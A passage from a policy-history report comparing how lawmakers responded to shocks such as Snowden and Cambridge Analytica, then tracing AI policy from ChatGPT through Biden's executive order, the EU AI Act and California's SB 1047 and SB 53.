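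The committee approved its version in October 2013 by 48 votes to 1, and the full Parliament approved the same text in March 2014 by 621 to 10. The text allowed fines of up to 5% of turnover, according to Pinsent Masons (2014). On the day of the March vote, a companion directive on police use of data passed by only 371 to 276, so members were not supporting privacy laws indiscriminately.

Governments were slower. Ermert (2014), in *European Parliament decides for single data protection standard*, reported that the member states had not finished their own version in time to negotiate before the 2014 election. Germany shows how far a government's conduct can differ from its stated position. According to Rossi's interviews, before Snowden it had been among the regulation's fiercest opponents in the Council, where governments negotiate. Afterwards Merkel publicly blamed Britain for the delay,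 but in December 2013 a source told *Der Spiegel* that Germany was still holding up the work. Parliament and the Council adopted the GDPR in April 2016, almost three years after the first disclosures, with a maximum fine of 4%, and it applied from May 2018.

Rossi, like Laurer and Seidl, argues that Snowden's disclosures kept the GDPR from being watered down. The order of events supports this view, though nobody can know how weak Parliament's text would otherwise have been. The disclosures changed the content of an existing proposal, which was possible only because the text was open for amendment that summer, but they may not have sped it up. A trade association complained, accurately, that Snowden had exposed spying by governments, while the regulation mainly restricted companies. The American drug amendments of 1962 had been just as loosely related to thalidomide. The GDPR remains in force,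 though the Commission proposed loosening parts of it in November 2025.

### Cambridge Analytica and Frances Haugen, 2018 and 2021

In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users without their consent. Facebook later put the number at up to 87 million. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified before both houses of Congress in April, and members of both parties said the United States needed a privacy law.

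Congress had still not passed a federal privacy law by September 2026, when *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) reported that experts saw almost no chance of one passing that year. A House committee approved a bill by 53 votes to 2 in 2022, but it never reached the floor. A bipartisan proposal failed in 2024. Republicans introduced another bill in April 2026, and *Springtime in Washington means its time for another round of federal privacy* (Kerry, 2026) describes such bills as a springtime ritual of election years. The same dispute has blocked all of them. Businesses want federal law to preempt state laws, but California and other states with stricter rules refuse to give them up. Similar disputes had held up the recombinant DNA and oil spill bills.

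California passed a privacy law 103 days after the scandal broke. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, had already written his own privacy law and was collecting signatures to put it to a public vote. His campaign submitted 625,000 signatures in May, according to Californians for Consumer Privacy's *California Consumer Privacy Act Clears Major Hurdle* (2018). Facebook, which had given $200,000 to the opposing campaign, stopped contributing. In June Mactaggart offered to withdraw the initiative if legislators passed a comparable law by the 28th, the last day he could withdraw it. The legislature passed the California Consumer Privacy Act a few hours before the deadline, as IAPP's *California passes landmark privacy legislation* reports, and the governor signed it the same day.

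Companies that disliked a privacy bill in Congress could delay it and keep the existing rules, but blocking the California bill would have left them facing a public vote on a version they liked less. A law passed by initiative is also much harder for the legislature to amend. Opponents therefore had good reason to let the bill through, whatever they thought of privacy, and legislators' votes under such a deadline are weak evidence of their beliefs. The law took effect in 2020, and voters strengthened it that November through another Mactaggart initiative.

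Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, told a Senate subcommittee in October 2021 that the company's own research had found Instagram harmful to some teenagers. Her testimony was an insider disclosure, like Jacob Coxon's resignation in 2026. Four months later, two senators introduced the Kids Online Safety Act, which would give platforms a duty of care, a legal obligation to prevent certain harms to minors. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it.

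Both chambers tried again in 2026. In June the House passed its own package, without the duty of care, by 267 to 117 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). In August a Senate committee unanimously approved the version that included the duty (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). The bill's sponsor then tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. Members of each chamber called the duty of care a red line (Roll Call, 2026, *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck*). Five years after Haugen's testimony, nearly everyone in Congress favoured protecting children online, but the two houses could not agree on a text. Congress had meanwhile passed only narrower measures, such as a 2025 law on removing intimate images posted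 without consent.

### The five cases compared

| Case | Time from shock to law | Draft ready? | Who could block? | Durable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PATRIOT Act, September 2001 | 45 days | Many provisions, from earlier failed proposals | Either house, but few members dared | Mostly. Congress made most expiring sections permanent |
| Germany, March 2011 | 3 days to moratorium, under 5 months to law | Yes, the 2002 phase-out law | The governing parties, which had reversed | Yes, last reactors closed in 2023 |
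| SOPA and PIPA, January 2012 | No law. Leaders shelved both bills in 2 days | Yes, and the protest defeated it | Party leaders, or 41 senators | The defeat held |
| Snowden, June 2013 | Almost 3 years to adoption, 5 to application | Yes, proposed in January 2012 | Parliament, or enough member states | Yes |
| Cambridge Analytica, March 2018, and Haugen, October 2021 | California: 103 days. No general federal law by autumn 2026 | California: yes. Federal: competing bills | California: the legislature, at the price of a public vote. Federal: either house | California: yes |

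What politicians said changed quickly in all five cases, and within days in three of them. In the fastest case a law passed within weeks, while in the slowest none had passed after more than eight years, so a quick change in what politicians say is a poor guide to when they will legislate. The changes also differed in kind. Merkel reversed a policy she had just enacted, most of SOPA's new opponents were taking a position for the first time, and members of Congress who called for a privacy law after 2018 had not agreed on what it should contain.

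Every law in the table drew on text or ideas that predated the shock, but preparation alone was not enough. SOPA was also ready and did not pass, and Congress has had many privacy bills to consider. The cases that produced laws differ from the others mainly in the political consequences of blocking a bill. Blocking the PATRIOT Act risked blame for the next attack, and blocking California's bill meant a public vote on something stricter. A member of Congress who holds up a federal privacy bill faces no comparable consequence. Five cases are too few to prove this explanation, and such consequences are easy to identify after a law has passed, but in California they were stated in a public offer a week before legislators voted.

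Most of the successful drafts came from people inside government: Justice Department lawyers, the German coalition of 2002 and the European Commission. Mactaggart was the exception, but he had money and a procedure that let him bypass the legislature. Most of what the PATRIOT Act and the German phase-out changed outlasted the governments that passed them, even though these were the fastest national laws of the five.

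## ChatGPT and the first wave of attention, 2022 to 2023

Politicians took up AI in 2023 without a disaster to prompt them. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Little more than a year later, the US president had signed an executive order on AI, the British government had hosted a summit on its dangers, and the European Union had agreed on rules for the models behind such chatbots. ChatGPT only loosely fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because it did no sudden harm, but it let millions of people, including legislators and their staff, see at about the same time what the technology could do.

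### AI on the agenda before ChatGPT

Before ChatGPT, AI was mainly a subject for specialists, though governments were already paying some attention to it. Twenty-four countries published national AI strategies in 2019, three times as many as in 2023, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. In the US Congress, the number of bills on AI rose sharply between 2015 and 2021, but the report's 2022 edition found that only 2% became law.

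For *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), the political scientist Daniel Schiff studied who drew American politicians' attention to AI. He collected 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI from 2017 to 2019, every tweet about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mentioned the subject. Members of Congress posted only 1,477 tweets about AI in three years, fewer than three per seat. Schiff used keyword lists to identify whether each message emphasised innovation and economic growth, ethics, competition with China, or more than one of these.

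Interest in AI was growing everywhere, so a simple correlation would have linked almost any two groups. Schiff therefore used time-series models that account for trends and for activity carrying over from one week to the next. He tested whether the public and Congress were unusually active in the same weeks. In a second analysis, he modeled the public, Congress and the newspaper together to test whether each one's activity over the previous two weeks predicted the activity of the others.

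When public tweets rose by one standard deviation, members of Congress sent 22.4% more tweets about AI that week, or about one and a half extra. The reverse effect was only 2.4%. The second analysis supported this result, with public activity explaining 9 to 10% of the variation in Congress's attention. The public also appeared to influence Congress's tweets about innovation, with an effect of 20%, but Schiff found no statistically significant effect for ethics or competition. Yet the share of Congress's AI tweets about ethics grew from almost nothing to about half, so members' interest in ethics probably came from somewhere else.

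People who tweet with the hashtag #AI are not a cross-section of the public, and a news event could have prompted both them and members of Congress in the same week. Schiff's estimate for ethics was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but at 13% it was more than half the size of the overall effect, so it doesn't rule out an effect. The study supports the modest conclusion that Congress gave AI little attention before 2020, and gave it more when people outside Congress did. ChatGPT then raised outside interest far above any level in Schiff's data.

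### The letters and the hearing, March to July 2023

ChatGPT gained an estimated 100 million users in about two months. On 22 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Elon Musk, who was setting up his own AI company.

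No leading laboratory paused, and no government forced one to. The letter also listed less drastic measures, including outside audits, watermarks for AI-generated content, and official tracking of large concentrations of computing power. Versions of several appeared in government plans later that year, though other people had been proposing them too.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May. He asked Congress to create an agency that would license the most capable AI models, set safety standards for them and require independent audits. The request seemed to go against OpenAI's interests, but licensing could have burdened smaller competitors more. Eight days later Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the EU's planned AI law. He withdrew the remark within days. His testimony is better evidence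 that he accepted regulation in principle than of which rules he would have tolerated.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in the field. The statement proposed no policy, which made it easier to sign. The smoke experiment Yudkowsky cited suggests that the statement mattered because politicians could now repeat the concern without seeming foolish, though other prominent researchers still rejected it.

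The language of bills in Congress was already changing. *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI* (GWU IDDP, 2023), a George Washington University review from that summer, found that bills in the previous Congress had mostly dealt with discrimination, privacy, manipulation and other present harms. The new bills seemed to acknowledge both these harms and the more speculative danger of systems that escape human control. The review called the result a "scattered approach".

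The first agreement with companies came on 21 July, when seven firms, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would test their systems before release, let outsiders test them, and share information about risks. The commitments were voluntary, and the firms faced no penalty for breaking them.

### Britain changes its emphasis

The British government published a white paper on AI on 29 March 2023, a week after the pause letter. It proposed that existing regulators apply five general principles, including safety and fairness, in their own fields. It proposed no new regulator and no immediate legislation. Officials had outlined this plan in July 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

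Less than four weeks later, the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Its purpose was at first partly commercial, because ministers wanted Britain to have its own large AI models. In late May, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In June he announced an international summit on AI safety, and the government chose Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce. Hogarth, a technology investor, had published an essay in April urging companies to slow down. By September the taskforce was concentrating on safety research and had been renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, after the term for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

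The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration on AI's risks. Britain also turned its taskforce into an AI Safety Institute, which Stanford HAI calls the first government-backed body of its kind. The government had modelled the taskforce on the one that bought Covid vaccines in 2020. It had no detailed plan for an AI institute prepared in advance, but it didn't need one because ministers could create and fund the body without a new law.

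In seven months Britain went from a plan with no new institution to running its own institute for testing AI models. Its position on regulation hardly changed. Sunak said shortly before the summit that he would not rush to regulate, and in February 2024 the government confirmed the white paper's approach. Companies gave the institute access to their models voluntarily. Attention in Britain jumped and ministers spent money on a danger they had barely discussed a year earlier, which suggests that some attitudes also changed, but the government imposed no binding duty on any developer.

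### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release. Most of the order instructed federal agencies on subjects from civil rights to education. Its most demanding section required companies to tell the government if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data. Companies also had to report the results of their safety tests and how they protected the model from theft.

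The order based these reporting duties on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president demand information from industry and penalizes refusal. The duties were therefore binding but limited. No company needed permission to train or release a model, and as far as outsiders could estimate, no existing model had reached the main threshold.

Much of the order extended earlier work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, had published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. This was less than two months after ChatGPT's release, but Congress had required the framework in a law that took effect in January 2021. The order told NIST to write a companion to it for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, and NIST did so in 2024. The order's requirement to report safety tests built on promises that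 companies had made in July.

The compute threshold was newer, but researchers had been discussing computing power as a way to govern AI since at least 2018. A developer can estimate a model's training compute in advance, and models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. In October 2022 the United States used measures of chip performance to decide which AI chips companies could sell to China. In July 2023 Markus Anderljung and colleagues gave 10²⁶ operations as an example of a possible threshold in their paper *Frontier AI Regulation*. That number entered federal policy within four months, after years of work on the concept. It would become outdated, though, because better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute.

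A president can issue an executive order faster than Congress can pass a law, but an order is also easier to undo. President Trump revoked this one in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a rule that would have made the reports routine.

### Drafts already under way in Brussels and Beijing

The European Commission's draft AI Act, proposed in April 2021, sorted AI systems by use. A system for screening job applicants would face strict duties, for example, while a spam filter would face almost none. This approach worked badly for a model that can screen applicants, write poetry and explain chemistry, because its developer may not know what customers will do with it.

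EU governments had noticed this problem before ChatGPT. The joint position they adopted on 6 December 2022, six days after the chatbot's release, had a section on general-purpose AI but left most of the details for later. The European Parliament went further in June 2023 and added duties for the developers of "foundation models", the large models on which others build products. In November, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France and Germany each had a promising AI company they did not want to burden.

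Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023. All developers of general-purpose models must document how their models work, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

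ChatGPT drew attention to the EU's AI Act while the text could still be amended, and legislators strengthened part of it. The Snowden disclosures had a similar effect on the GDPR. Legislators reached a deal on the AI Act a year after ChatGPT's release, but the rules for general-purpose models applied only from August 2025, more than four years after the first draft. Those rules remain in force, although the EU has since delayed other parts of the act.

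China imposed binding rules sooner. Its measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release. The regulator could build on its rules for synthetic media, which it had completed before ChatGPT became famous and which took effect in January. Stanford HAI notes that the final version of the generative AI measures was softer than the draft. Developers no longer had to ensure that their training data was true and accurate, only to take effective measures to improve it. China's speed fits the theory of institutional friction, since its regulator needed no vote in an independent legislature, but a single comparison cannot prove the theory.

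### How large the jump was

The size of the jump depends on the measure. Stanford HAI searched the legislative records of 80 countries for "artificial intelligence" and found that mentions rose 74%, from 1,247 in 2022 to 2,175 in 2023. Mentions had already been growing by about a third a year since 2016, but roughly half of the increase between 2016 and 2023 came in the final year. By this measure, worldwide attention had been rising for years and suddenly began to rise faster.

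Congressional hearings changed much more abruptly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 5 witnesses at hearings on AI in 2017, 18 in 2022 and 131 in 2023. About 90% of the increase happened between 2022 and 2023. This is hard to reconcile with the view that elite attention to AI changes slowly, at least in the United States.

| Measure | 2022 | 2023 | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|
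| Mentions of AI in legislatures worldwide | 1,247 | 2,175 | 1,889 in 2024, in fewer countries |
| Witnesses at congressional hearings on AI | 18 | 131 | 102 in 2025 |
| AI bills proposed in Congress | 88 | 181 | 221 in 2024 |
| US federal regulations on AI | 16 | 25 | 58 in 2025 |
| National laws mentioning AI, worldwide | 39 | 28 | 40 in 2024 |

Mentions appear to fall after 2023 only because the sample changed. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) found that mentions rose by 21% in 2024 in the countries it could still search. The doubling of bills in Congress, however, overstates the rise in attention, because 2023 was the first year of a new Congress, when members usually introduce more bills. But the number rose again in 2024, the second year, so the timing cannot explain the whole increase.

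Attention has not fallen back to its level before ChatGPT. Hearings in 2025 had about a fifth fewer witnesses than in 2023, the same point in the previous two-year cycle, but more than five times as many as in 2022. Industry's share of witnesses also rose, from 13% in 2017 and 2018 to 37% in 2025, while government's share fell from 35% to 10%. This gave the companies that new rules would affect more opportunity to describe the problem to legislators.

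The number of national laws that mentioned AI fell in the year that attention jumped, and Stanford HAI judged only 2 of the 28 laws passed in 2023 to be mainly about AI. American states were more active. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a tracker of state bills, counted fewer than 200 on AI in 2023, more than 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025. States passed 150 AI laws in 2025, about three times as many as in 2023. Many of these laws cover narrow subjects, such as faked images in election campaigns.

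### Why Congress passed no general law

Members of Congress introduced more than 150 bills on AI in 2023 and 2024 and passed none, according to VCU RISE, an institute at Virginia Commonwealth University. Stanford HAI, which also counts laws that deal with AI only in part, reports one law in 2023 and four in 2024. By either count, Congress passed no comprehensive law on AI.

Even with the wider definition, only a little over 1% of the bills became law, compared with 2% between 2015 and 2021. As with gun bills after mass shootings, the burst of attention led to many more bills but did not make any one of them more likely to pass. By February 2026, members of the next Congress had introduced 145 AI bills and passed one, according to Legis1's *This Week in AI on Capitol Hill*. Eleven more cleared committees that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's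 *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

Part of the explanation is that when attention arrived, Congress had no bill on frontier AI close to passing, as it had with Kefauver's drug bill in 1962, and no draft comparable to the EU's draft AI Act of 2021. The Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held nine closed forums with executives, researchers and campaigners in the autumn of 2023. They led to a policy roadmap in May 2024, six months before the elections.

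Anna Lenhart, who worked on technology policy as a congressional staffer until 2023, observed in *Welcome to Session 2 of the 118th US Congress* (Lenhart, 2024) that Congress already had dozens of relevant proposals, including bills on data protection and competition, but that lawmakers treated AI as a new subject and began again. People who worried about frontier AI had fewer bills to offer. *Advanced AI Governance*, a review of research in the field, found more organised literature on describing the problem than on drafting concrete proposals. It listed many kinds of proposal, from temporary pauses to licences and controls on computing hardware, but a licensing bill would also have to specify who must apply for a licence, on what grounds an official may refuse it, and who pays for the inspectors.

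Having draft legislation ready might not have been enough. As with federal privacy law, opponents could block a bill with little political risk, because there had been no disaster that voters might blame on a senator who delayed the bill.

The failed bills may still prove useful. The American Civil Liberties Union and CNTR, a research centre at Brown University, compared the text of 1,804 state and federal AI bills from 2023 to April 2025 by computer and found that they often borrow and refine one another's language (ACLU and CNTR, 2026). A state bill that passes can therefore include clauses from a federal bill that failed.

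### Was the window too small?

In December 2024, Anton Leicht, a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, wrote in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) that organisations concerned about frontier AI had worked hard to use the policy window that opened after ChatGPT, but that it was starting to look too small for their ambitions. California's governor had just vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests for frontier models. Biden's order was in danger after Trump's election victory. The EU had passed its AI Act, but it was unpopular in the member states that mattered most for AI. Only Britain seemed to be keeping most of its commitments.

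Leicht traced these disappointments to timing. The window opened before AI had done much large-scale harm, so advocates had to justify restrictions with predictions. They usually hedged these predictions, but busy officials remembered only the frightening scenarios. Some officials came to believe that AI would very soon help people make biological weapons. When early tests suggested that the models of the time gave only limited help, advocates who had stressed this danger lost credibility. Rules against future harms are also at a political disadvantage because companies feel the cost at once, while nobody can point to a disaster that the rules prevented.

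The campaigns also created lasting opponents. In California, start-ups and academics who favoured openly available models kept fighting SB 1047 after its sponsors had made substantial concessions. Leicht expected these opponents to organise faster next time. In Europe, safety advocates who wanted only the rules for general-purpose models ended up defending the whole AI Act and shared its unpopularity. Leicht thought safety advocates should have put more effort into institutions such as the AI safety institutes. These met less resistance when governments founded them, and could build the expertise and credibility to make recommendations when policy attention next rose.

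Leicht acknowledged that this advice depends on how AI develops. If its dangers grow fairly smoothly, medium-sized harms will alert politicians before the worst ones arrive, and advocates can wait. If the dangers could jump without warning, 2023 might have been the only chance, and he wrote that in that case advocates should, if anything, have pushed harder.

Later events support part of Leicht's argument. Trump revoked the executive order, as Leicht had feared, but the British and American institutes, also created by executive decision alone, lasted longer. The British one still exists as the AI Security Institute, and the American one continued under a new name.

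The European rules for general-purpose models are evidence against Leicht's forecast. They went through the kind of legislative fight he considered so damaging, and they are the most demanding rules to survive from the 2023 wave. The need for agreement between Parliament and the member states slowed the AI Act, but it also protects these rules, because repealing them would require another agreement. California doesn't fit his forecast neatly either. A year after vetoing SB 1047, its governor signed SB 53, which makes developers of large models disclose their safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Leicht could reply that SB 53 passed because it required less of developers. Kingdon would probably have called the first bill "softening up", and the result is consistent with both views.

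Nobody can test Leicht's main claim, that advocates would be in a stronger position today if they had asked for less in 2023. Hearings stayed frequent and bills kept coming after the prospects for federal safety rules had worsened, so the small window he describes did not close for lack of attention. He was right to expect another surge of concern. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate over slowing frontier AI that dominated American technology policy that month. Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

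## The turn toward competition and deregulation, 2024 to mid-2026

Attention to AI stayed high after 2023, but American leaders began to describe AI differently. Congress still heard from far more witnesses on AI in 2025 than it had before ChatGPT. Lawmakers introduced over 1,000 AI bills in the first four months of 2025, most of them in the states, according to R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025). Senators had talked mainly about AI's dangers and how to control them in 2023, but by early 2025 the president and the Senate minority leader were both talking about a race with China.

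Baumgartner and Jones would call this a change of policy image. Federal policy changed with the image, and European policy partly did, but California and New York passed safety laws anyway. A change of image explains only some of these shifts. Others came from elections, organised opposition, or advocates moving a dispute to a different venue, and a few fit none of these mechanisms.

### The veto of SB 1047

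The first big setback for safety rules came before the 2024 presidential election, when California's Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047. The state legislature had passed the bill, written by state senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024. Brice (2024), in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, reported that it covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models and take precautions against catastrophic harm, and would have faced a form of liability. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen them. Congress had passed nothing comparable, so the bill would in effect have set a national standard.

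Technology companies lobbied hard against California's AI bill. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reports that OpenAI was among the opponents. Only a year earlier, the company's chief executive had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected to regulating models based on their cost and computing power. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill would have applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model.

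Organised opposition explains the veto better than a change of image does. Wiener needed majorities in two houses and then the governor's signature, while the companies opposing the bill only had to persuade the governor. Newsom may also have meant the reasons he gave in his veto message. That same month he asked three academics to study how California should govern frontier AI. A year later he signed a different safety bill, which suggests the study wasn't one of the many that politicians commission to bury a subject.

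### A new president and a Chinese chatbot

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's order on AI safety, on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. It was the 59th of 78 Biden-era actions he revoked in a single order, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The opening section of Trump's order contains complaints about diversity programmes, immigration, climate policy and inflation, but does not mention AI.

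Three days later Trump signed an order specifically on AI, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order made it American policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Officials had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

This reversal came less than fifteen months after Biden issued his order. It did not require anyone to change their mind, because voters had replaced the president who made the decision.

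US stocks lost more than $1 trillion in value on 27 January (Meyer, 2025) as American investors reacted to the cheap and capable models of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Trump spoke of "a wake-up call for our industries". The Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, who had run the closed forums on AI in 2023, compared the news to Sputnik. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks*, he warned that if America fell behind China on AI it would "fall behind everywhere", and he asked for the legislation and investments needed to win. He did not mention safety there, though he said that innovation had guided his work on AI in the previous Congress too.

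DeepSeek fits the definition of a focusing event better than ChatGPT did, because it was sudden and did visible harm, at least to investors. It cannot have caused the White House's change in policy, since Trump had made AI dominance official policy four days earlier. But it gave both parties a reason to describe AI as a race. Schumer's request for investment also matches how Congress responded to Sputnik.

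### The Paris summit

In February 2025, governments met in Paris for another of the AI summits that Britain had started at Bletchley Park. Vice President JD Vance told them that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, 61 countries and regional blocs signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused.

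The two governments refused for different reasons. The American government reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and inclusivity. The British government, as BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported, said the text did too little to address "harder questions around national security". By its own account, Britain wanted more attention to serious risks, so its refusal is poor evidence that it had stopped caring about safety. The declaration was not binding in any case.

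Three days after Vance's speech, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would study weapons, cyberattacks and crime, but not bias or freedom of speech. The minister responsible said the institute's work "won't change". The Trump administration later turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Describing the institutes in terms of security or innovation may have helped them survive, though neither had the power to restrict companies.

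European leaders were also changing how they talked about AI. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, defended the need for safe AI but promised to "cut red tape" (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’*).

R Street illustrates the change in Washington with two Senate hearings. In May 2023, senators and witnesses discussed new agencies, licences and audits. The May 2025 hearing was titled "Winning the AI Race", and its chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, wanted to remove restraints on the industry. This contrast exaggerates how far individual senators had moved, because different committees held the hearings and Republicans had won control of the Senate in between.

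Sam Altman of OpenAI testified at both hearings, so his testimony allows a fairer comparison. In 2023 he asked for a licensing agency, but in 2025 he said that requiring advance approval would be "disastrous". R Street, which itself favours light regulation, suggests that the new tone in Washington encouraged executives to change their approach. That can only be part of the explanation, because OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 before Trump won the 2024 election.

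### The moratorium on state AI laws

In the spring of 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to that year's budget bill, which the House passed by one vote. A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so it gave the moratorium's supporters a venue where they could avoid the usual 60-vote threshold. But the Byrd Rule excludes measures that are mainly about something other than the budget. As Inside Privacy explains, Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium so that states would have to comply with it to remain eligible for certain federal broadband money.

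The rewritten version satisfied the Senate's rules but created new opponents. Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states objected. *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, adds that the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress also opposed the moratorium. Industry groups campaigned for it, and one funded by Meta announced a seven-figure advertising campaign.

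Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, argued that the moratorium would undermine state laws on children's safety and privacy. She and Cruz agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt some state laws, but the deal collapsed during a 27-hour voting session. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

Cruz must therefore have voted to remove his own proposal, so the tally does not measure how many senators disliked it. Once Blackburn had abandoned the deal, supporters had little reason to publicly back a proposal that was going to fail. The defeat is another example of organised opposition, this time against the industry. As with SOPA in 2012, people who disagreed about what the law should be could still agree to block a proposal. Blackburn's objections were not about frontier AI, but the vote left states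 free to regulate it.

### A House hearing on superintelligence

While senators were still arguing over the moratorium in late June, the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI. *Washington is waking up to AGI*, from the weekly newsletter Transformer, quotes members who seemed alarmed by AI itself as well as by China. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, said that neither American nor Chinese AI "should be released until we know it's safe". He was preparing a bill requiring AGI to follow human values and the laws that apply to people. Jill Tokuda, also a Democrat, asked what would happen if any country, including the United States, lost control of such a system. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, suspected the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many members. Others asked about outside checks on safety, AI that automates AI research, and an international agreement modelled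 on the Geneva Conventions.

The usual mechanisms don't explain this well. There had been no election or disaster since the administration changed course. The race with China may have led members to the subject, because a politician who wants America to be the first to build AGI has to consider that somebody might build it, and then what it might do. Members discussed both competition and danger at the same hearing, so the image of competition had not replaced the image of danger.

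Transformer's writer thought this interest would last longer than the excitement of spring 2023, but admitted this might be wishful thinking. The hearing is good evidence that members were paying attention, but weaker evidence of how they would vote. Congress was considering a ban on state AI rules that same week.

### California tries again

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), the academics whom Newsom had commissioned, published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025. They neither supported nor opposed any particular bill. They recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders check those disclosures, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that someone collect reports of harm.

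They also warned that "policy windows do not remain open indefinitely", citing the early internet. Its designers had built it for a small, trusted community. By the 1970s researchers were warning about weak computer security. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself to 5 to 10% of connected machines within a day. Newspapers covered the incident widely. The government prosecuted Morris but did not require structural repairs. As businesses and the public came online, the flaws became very hard to remove.

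This window closed because too many people had come to depend on the technology, unlike most of the windows Kingdon described. A government could pay constant attention to AI and still miss a window of this kind. The example does not prove that stricter early rules would have been better overall, since Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that the same early choices made the internet's benefits possible.

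The report describes how weaker federal tobacco rules preempted those of states that tried to respond firmly to the harms of smoking. This history is relevant to the moratorium, which the Senate voted on two weeks after the report came out.

The report also described evidence that had appeared since the SB 1047 veto. OpenAI had rated its models as medium risk for help with weapons, hacking and autonomous operation. Anthropic had added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach a given level of performance with less computing power, which supported Newsom's doubts about thresholds based on cost and computation.

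Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they apply recognised safety standards and best practices. Companies and the public can report dangerous incidents to the state's emergency services office, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties from companies that break the law (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure, whereas SB 1047 relied on mandatory safeguards and liability. The governor's office cited Congress's failure to act as one reason for the law.

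The same governor and senator were involved both times, so turnover does not explain the change. In his veto message, Newsom had accepted the need for safety rules, so he could sign SB 53 without reversing that view. Sabatier's account of opponents who learn from their arguments and compromise fits best. Organised opposition still shaped the result, because legislators had changed the bill significantly at AI developers' request.

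### New York and the federal order

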